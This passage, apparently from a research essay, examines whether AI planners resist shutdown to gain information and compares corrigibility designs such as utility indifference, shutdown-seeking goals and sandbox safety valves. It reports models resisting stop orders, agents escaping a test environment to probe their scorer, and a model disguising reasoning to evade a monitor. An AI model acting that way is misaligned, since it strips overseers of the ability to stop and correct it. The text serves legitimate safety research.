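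Qwen is responsible for much of that. Its rate fell from 21.6% in the first tenth to 2.9% in the last. An information motive would predict that fall, but most of Qwen's early objections were that the request looked fake, and these became rarer as the recording went on. If we leave out every response that called the request suspicious, the Terminal-Bench rate across all models is about 1.1% in the first tenth, 3.5% just past halfway and 1.6% in the last, so resistance is lowest at the start, when the most is left to learn. In the runs without the check, Qwen's rate rose from 35.5% to 60%.

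This counts against information as the main motive, but not decisively. Position in a recording is a poor measure of how much an agent still has to learn, and the changes in the middle of Terminal-Bench fit neither prediction well. An information-seeker could also resist late if a stop would destroy results it hasn't yet delivered. The loss is then C + D, as for the robots that had to carry their maps back to base, and D grows as the work goes on. Gemini's reasoning in the DeepMind experiment hints at this, since its aim was sometimes only to avoid losing its progress. An agent whose work is saved continuously doesn't have this reason to resist late.

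### What do automated research agents do?

Research agents would be the natural place to look for an information motive, but no published shutdown test seems to include them. Biyani and colleagues list scientific workflows and open-ended research among the settings their method has yet to cover. Some evidence does exist on how research agents end their work when nobody orders them to stop.

Current AI agents often end their own work early. The materials-science agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) had 24 hours for each investigation and received regular prompts to continue. A run ended when the agent took no action for three rounds in a row, and every run ended before the 24 hours were up. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and quit after about 65 seconds without running any experiments.

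Some designers therefore make their agents keep working. The aerospace agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) must run at least six experiments, varying at least four aspects of the design, before it may stop short of its target. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) instructs its agents to keep running meaningful experiments until they reach a set running time. If such an agent put off a stop order, it might only be following its instructions. The controller in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) is closer to the planner, since it pauses for human feedback when further investigation seems unlikely to add much.

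Agents that carry on for too long often do so for reasons other than gaining information. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that kept querying a source after judging its answers useless. When the researchers doubled the stated budget of actions, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and succeeded no more often. A planner that maximized information would have stopped querying the source once it expected to learn nothing more from it.

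Perez recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored them worked. That information was useful for their test, so the incident doesn't show that they valued learning for its own sake. They also weren't responding to a stop order.

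### What experiment would isolate an information motive?

Researchers would need to vary how much is left to learn while keeping the task the same. Suppose an agent has to measure 20 samples and fill in a table with 20 rows. After the tenth row, it receives a verified order to stop. In one version, the remaining ten samples are exact copies of those it has already measured, so measuring them would give it no new information. In the other, each remaining sample is new, and measuring it would give the agent one bit of information.

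Both versions leave ten rows unfinished, and the order to stop comes at the same point in the same words. A wish to finish, confusion about priorities and doubt about the sender should therefore affect both equally. If agents resist more when stopping means missing ten bits of information, information is the likely reason. The agent's score must depend only on filling in the rows, because otherwise new samples would also make the task more valuable.

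In another version, researchers could tell the agent that a colleague will measure the remaining samples. This would give the agent less reason to resist if it cares whether people get the answers, but not if it values only its own learning.

The experiment would have to be large. If about 1% of agents disobey in one version and 2% in the other, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 2,300 runs of each. The experiment should also let the agent influence whether the order is sent, since ShutdownMod would score an agent as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of sending the order. To identify agents that are simply bad at stopping, researchers could count the actions each agent takes after it has enough evidence to finish, a measure proposed in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026).

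Today's language models might show no difference between the versions just because nobody trained them to value information. A more revealing test would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding one for each bit of information it gains and the other for each row it completes, and then give both the same order to stop.

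## Which designs remove the incentive, and what do they cost?

If the copy rewarded for information did resist the order, its developers would want to remove the incentive and keep the experiments. A planner avoids termination only when all five conditions listed earlier hold, so removing any one is enough. Engineers can limit the system's influence over termination with a switch that it can't reach. Other designs change how the system plans or what it values, so that it has no reason to interfere with the switch.

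### Choosing one experiment at a time

A greedy selector never gives up information now to keep a campaign going later. The most developed safety proposal that selects experiments this way is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. As described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the system would assign probabilities to competing theories, and a neural network called the experiment generator would propose experiments to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the system's data.

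To train the generator, developers first need estimates of how much each experiment would teach. They get these from simulated examples:

1. The current generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system draws a theory at random, according to its current beliefs.
3. The system simulates a result, assuming that the theory is true and that someone performs the experiment.

The generator then learns to propose experiments more often when they should provide more information. This is slightly weaker than greedy selection, which always chooses the best experiment. If three experiments offer 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the generator proposes them in proportion to those numbers, it averages 1.5 bits per experiment, while a greedy selector gets 2.

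The assumption that someone performs the experiment also affects the incentive to avoid shutdown. An ordinary greedy selector can still have a reason to avoid a stop that would prevent the current reading. Suppose a two-bit test runs during the day, when there is a 30% chance that the manager will stop it before the reading, and a 1.5-bit test runs at night, when nobody is there to stop it. The day test is worth 1.4 bits on average, so the selector chooses the night test. The Scientist AI procedure leaves the chance of cancellation out of the calculation, so the tests score 2 and 1.5 bits and the generator ranks the day test higher. The procedure can still account for run failures if the simulated results include a broken instrument.

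Bengio and colleagues also worry that a system might tamper with its sources of information. They recommend ruling this out when designing an experiment, and modelling the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world where the experiment takes place. In such a model, protecting the AI's computer can't improve any result.

### Training without feedback from the world

LawZero, the organisation building Scientist AI, has since made the separation stricter. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the central requirement consequence invariance, which means that training must give the system no signal about what its predictions led to in the world. The system can learn only from how accurately it answers each question, using data that already exist. A goal of long-run accuracy would break this rule, and the 2025 proposal warns that a system with that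 goal could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a second LawZero paper, gives the mathematical version. It defines training as consequence-invariant if its treatment of the predictors it could produce stays the same under every relabelling of the future that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails on a future fair coin is a simple example of such a relabelling.

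Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but publishing the first one's answers would make heads more likely. A training process that favoured the first predictor for this reason would treat the predictors differently after the swap, so the definition excludes it. The definition still allows a training process to penalize a predictor for giving the coin the wrong probability. According to the 2026 paper, this property is difficult to check from a system's outward behaviour.

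The drawback is that the system no longer seeks new information. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system averages the two theories' predictions and does not try to find the experiment that would distinguish them. It therefore loses nothing when an experimental campaign ends, but someone else has to run the campaign.

In the second paper, a scaffold, ordinary software that calls the predictor and acts on its answers, can do that job. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 argument covers the predictor and explicitly leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds for other work. A scaffold that used the predictor's probabilities to plan twenty tests ahead would value continuing, as any lookahead planner does.

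### How lookahead can return

A greedy selector remains short-sighted no matter how many tests it runs. On its twentieth test, it still gives no weight to the twenty-first. But its horizon depends on what counts as one experiment. If a designer lets it propose a year of adaptive testing as a single experiment, it has a horizon of a year.

Training can also reward lookahead in a system that outputs only one experiment at a time. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a language model trained to design experiments this way. After the model proposes an experiment, a simulation runs up to K − 1 more, each chosen by the model. Training then favours proposals that led to more total information, with later gains discounted. The model would learn to consider only the immediate gain if K were 1, but with larger K it learns to set up later experiments. It could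 also learn to avoid shutdown, but only if the simulations included shutdowns that its choices affected.

Developers can bring the incentive back without training for lookahead. Suppose they try two greedy selectors in campaigns of twenty tests, where each test yields one bit. The first describes its plans in alarming detail, and managers stop 30% of its campaigns after one test. The second writes bland summaries, and managers stop only 10% after one test. The first averages 14.3 bits per campaign and the second 18.1. If the developers keep whichever selector learns more, they will select for not being stopped, even though neither selector looks ahead.

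Under Bengio and colleagues' 2026 requirements, developers may not choose between saved versions of the predictor according to errors measured after deployment. They must use only measures computed from the fixed dataset. A laboratory would have to follow the same rule for its experiment selector, which means giving up the most obvious way to measure how well the selector works.

### What greedy selection costs

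The loss in performance varies widely between problems. Greedy selection lost none in the search for one faulty production step, but it did worse than the lookahead planner in both plume simulations.

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) reports a harsher result for greedy selection, which picks each action by its immediate expected information gain. The system had to choose actions to find out which of several hidden structures governed its environment. In all four test environments, only a sequence of actions could tell the structures apart, so the expected information gain of the first action was exactly zero. The greedy selector had no basis for its first choice and took the first action in the list. It succeeded in two environments, while a search over whole sequences succeeded in all four. One of the greedy successes, in a maze, was luck, because reversing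 the list changed the success rate from 1 to 0.

Searching whole sequences is expensive, however. With four actions, four possible observations and six steps, it takes on the order of 17 million calculations.

*The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) finds that for one kind of Bayesian regression, choosing data points one at a time works nearly as well as fully planning the selection, at least under a stated mathematical condition. A laboratory whose tests are all available from the start may therefore lose little by choosing each test for its immediate value, but a laboratory that has to build instruments first could lose almost all the information that planning would have gained.

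### Planning as if nobody will stop the campaign

A lookahead planner can keep its long horizon if its model leaves out termination, but leaving out every kind of termination makes the planner more likely to damage equipment.

The designer therefore has to separate the two risks. Let f(x) be the chance that experiment x ends the campaign through a run failure, and q(x) the chance that a person ends it. The planner uses only the first:

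V = max over x of { EIG(x) + (1 − f(x)) · C }

An action that only lowers q(x) now adds nothing to the score, so the planner won't spend time on it. An action that lowers f(x) is still worth taking. In the 16-fault example, there are two tests, and test A has a 90% chance of breaking the instrument. This planner runs test B first and gets 3 bits, while a planner that ignores every kind of termination averages 2.2 bits.

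The drawback of ignoring the manager is that the planner may prepare for tests it never gets to run. Suppose A breaks the instrument 60% of the time, and there is an 80% chance that the manager will end the campaign after the first test. The planner ignores that chance, so it values starting with A at 2.8 bits and starting with B at 3, and it starts with B. Once the chance of stopping is included, starting with B yields 1.4 bits on average, while starting with A would have yielded 2.16. If the manager already expects a short campaign, it would be better to give the planner a horizon of one test.

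The planner also needs a false or incomplete picture of its situation. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes this criticism of safe interruptibility, an earlier proposal in which an agent follows its original goal until a signal interrupts it. The method works only if the agent's model of the world contains neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signal. That would be hard to ensure for a system that reads the laboratory's email and calendar.

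### Paying the planner for what it loses

A planner can know all about shutdown and still have no reason to avoid it, if its score makes up the loss. Suppose that whenever a person stops the campaign, the planner receives credit for the C bits it would otherwise have gained. Its plan is then worth:

EIG(x) + (1 − f(x)) · [ (1 − q(x)) · C + q(x) · C ]

The bracket equals C for any q(x), so the formula reduces to the previous one. The planner acts as if nobody will stop it, even if it predicts that someone will. It gets no credit for a run failure, so it still protects the instrument.

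Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse this idea under the name utility indifference. In their model, an agent acts, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down once the button is pressed. They prove that if a fixed reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will make sacrifices to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will make sacrifices to get it pressed.

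For a planner with two bits left to learn, a payment of one bit makes a shutdown a loss and a payment of three makes it a gain. The right payment also changes with every result, since C does. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction that depends on the agent's action:

correction = E[normal utility | not pressed] − E[shutdown utility | pressed]

They prove that, with this correction, the agent shuts down when the button is pressed and otherwise chooses exactly as if it believed nobody would press it.

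They also explain that this isn't enough, because the agent won't give up any utility, however little, to make sure that the machines and programs it creates obey shutdown commands. A planner writing control software for a furnace would leave out a stop command if adding it used up time worth 0.01 bits. A furnace that keeps running after a shutdown might be a disaster by the standards of the shutdown utility, but the correction compensates the planner for that too.

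One design, from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks the planner's aims in strict order, with a working off switch near the top and the task last, so that no amount of task success can outweigh a loss of control. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else could use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down.

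Soares and colleagues also object that the correction can reward an agent for causing its own shutdown, which they call managing the news. Suppose an agent will receive 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given "not pressed" is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount when the button is pressed, so building the arm appears to be worth 10.

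An experiment planner could make the same mistake. If half its samples are duds, it could arrange for someone to stop the campaign whenever it gets a dud, and receive credit as if every sample were good. The error comes from averaging over only the cases where nobody pressed the button. If the planner were credited with what it would have learned from the situation it was actually in, it would get no credit for a dud. Soares and colleagues suggest that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might help, but they don't work it out.

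There is also a practical difficulty, because the reward for being stopped is an estimate, while the gains from continuing are real. If the estimator assigns 3 bits to campaigns that usually yield 2, a system trained on these rewards will learn that being stopped earns more reward.

### Rewarding the system as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a newer way to balance the two sides. The designer gives the agent an option to refuse shutdown orders without penalty. The reward for each action is the long-run value that action would have if the agent refused all shutdown orders, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, and ignores all later rewards.

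Take the earlier planner with twenty one-bit tests left, a 30% chance of a stop before the next one, and a switch that takes one test's worth of time to disable:

| Choice | Original value (bits) | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, refuse orders | 20 | 20 |
| Disable the switch, accept orders | 19 | 19 + δ |
| Leave the switch alone, accept orders | 14 | 20 + δ |

The last choice is now the best. The planner keeps all its foresight, because the predicted value of 20 bits already includes everything it could learn later. The prediction also includes the risk of breaking an instrument, so the planner remains careful with equipment.

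The method works only if disabling the switch lowers the planner's score. Otherwise, both ways of accepting orders would score 20 + δ and the planner would have no reason to prefer the safe one. The design also gives the agent a working means of refusal, which would be a problem if training failed to instil the bonus for accepting. The first tests are encouraging but small. The method produced the intended behaviour in grid games, and adding it to a language model's prompt drastically reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to keep a monitor from catching it and shutting it down.

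### Comparing only campaigns of the same length

Patience makes the shutdown problem worse. Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. For example, suppose a planner has an endless supply of tests that each yield one bit. Removing a 30% chance of being stopped before the next test is worth 0.3/(1 − γ) bits to it, where γ is its discount factor. That is 3 bits when γ is 0.9 and 30 bits when γ is 0.99.

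Thornley suggests reading the theorems as a list of assumptions to break. A later proposal breaks the link between shutdown and preference by saying that the agent should prefer one possible future to another only if both have the same length. Such an agent prefers three bits of information to two if both come from five-test campaigns. It has no preference between two bits from a two-test campaign and five bits from a five-test campaign.

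Thornley uses the term preferential gap for a lack of preference that survives small improvements to one option. This differs from indifference, because a planner that was indifferent between the short and long campaigns would choose whichever one offered an extra 0.1 bits. A planner with a preferential gap between campaigns of different lengths won't start protecting its switch just because the longer campaign becomes slightly more rewarding.

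Thorstad describes a 2026 attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train agents of this kind. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where they could lengthen the game by moving onto a button. The researchers scored them on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the game's length, which is one bit if the agent makes two lengths equally likely and 0.47 bits if it chooses one of them 90% of the time. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of the most it could collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

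Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out the information a neutral planner gives up. Suppose a planner can freely choose between a campaign of two tests and one of twenty, with one bit per test. A fully neutral planner chooses each campaign half the time and averages 11 bits, when it could have had 20. It still scores 100% for usefulness, since it learns everything possible in whichever campaign it gets. If the longer campaign had 200 tests, the planner would average 101 bits instead of 200, and the loss can grow without limit as more tests are added.

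Thorstad compares the planner to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail. That person ignores how not paying affects whether they go to jail. The planner likewise does its best at each length and ignores its influence on the length.

The loss is smaller if people decide how long the campaign lasts, which a manager would usually want anyway. The manager can grant 200 tests, and the planner will use them well.

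*Corrigibility Transformation* raises the further problem that comparing futures length by length gives full weight to a long future, even an extremely unlikely one. After receiving a shutdown order that works 999,999 times in a million, the agent may still act to improve the one case in which it keeps running.

If the system stays switched on after its instrument breaks, the campaign keeps its length and the planner counts the break as a loss. If the designer treats the break as the end of the campaign, the planner no longer counts it as a loss. In the 16-fault example with two tests, starting with A gives the best result at either length, with two bits if the campaign ends after one test and four if it doesn't. Under that rule, the planner would start with A even if A broke the instrument 90% of the time.

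### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and making shutdown hard to reach. People let the system reach it in exchange for useful work. For example, a laboratory could promise to switch its planner off once the planner has identified the faulty production step. The planner would then value information only as a means to being shut down, and would have no reason to prolong the campaign.

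The goal of being shut down also acts as a tripwire. If developers fear that a system will learn to hack, they can protect its shutdown button with a cryptographic code. A system that learns to hack then uses the skill to switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson add that most goals leave an agent with something to do after it succeeds. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips can always gather more evidence that it really made them, which could use up resources indefinitely. A shutdown goal avoids this problem because the agent can't keep checking once it is off.

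In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving the system a useful secondary goal to pursue for as long as it can't shut itself down, and placing it inside two nested sandboxes. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can escape and reach a shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, if unrestricted web access is a worry, developers can set up a website that shuts the system down the first time it visits.

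Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who use this method would never create a dangerously capable system. It assumes that:

- every dangerous set of abilities includes enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- developers test a system that can escape before they build a dangerous one;
- the tested system does escape and press the button at once;
- the developers then stop building stronger systems.

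Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show how much has to go right. The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox.

The danger is that the system will provoke people into stopping it. A laboratory planner could contaminate samples or overheat a furnace until the manager shut it down. Soares and colleagues derived the same failure for a shutdown reward that is too high. Goldstein and Robinson think developers could manage this by responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system with too little computing power to cause trouble but delays the full shutdown it is designed to seek. If a design fails, it at least ends in a shutdown, and the developers can try again.

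That reply is persuasive for a system that makes pictures but much less so for one that controls a furnace, where the first provocation might injure someone. Conitzer adds that the system could shut itself down in a harmful way, waste time looking for a way to shut down, or find one only after people depend on it. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their system may resist attempts to change its goal, since losing the goal would make shutdown less likely.

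### Charging for continuation

If a planner follows the stopping rule in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, raising the charge for each experiment reduces how much the planner loses by being stopped. However, the laboratory then gets fewer experiments.

In the battery-capacity example, suppose the designer raises the planner's penalty per reading from 0.15 nats, the actual loss from taking one, to 0.25 nats. The planner then takes two readings instead of three. If it is stopped after the first, it loses 0.071 nats instead of 0.215, so its incentive to avoid being stopped falls by two thirds. The laboratory gives up little in exchange, because the third reading was worth only 0.044 nats after subtracting the actual loss.

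Removing the rest of the incentive means giving up more information. The charge has to exceed 0.32 nats to bring the loss to zero, and the planner then stops after one reading. The laboratory gives up 0.215 nats, the same amount that made the planner value continuing. A charge can remove the incentive completely only by making the remaining experiments not worth running. The charge also makes the planner less careful with its instruments, because their survival is worth less to it.

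| Design | Condition it removes or weakens | Effect on run failures | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | The planner looks past the next experiment | Protects at most the next reading | Misses experiments that pay off later; tuning on whole campaigns can restore the incentive |
| Planning as if nobody will stop it | Its model includes shutdown | Still avoids them, if the model keeps them separate | Prepares for tests it may never run |
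| Compensation for shutdown | It gets no credit after a shutdown | Still avoids them | Won't make its creations obey shutdown; may manage the news |
| Reward as if it had refused | It gains by refusing or preventing shutdown | Still avoids them | Needs a working option to refuse, and a switch that is costly to disable |
| Same-length preferences | It prefers longer campaigns | Avoids them only if a failure doesn't count as an ending | Gives up the benefits of longer campaigns |
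| Shutdown as the goal | It expects to lose by stopping | May cause them to get itself stopped | May provoke or manipulate people |
| Charge for continuing | It expects a large net gain from continuing | Less careful as the charge rises | Removes the whole incentive only by ending useful work |
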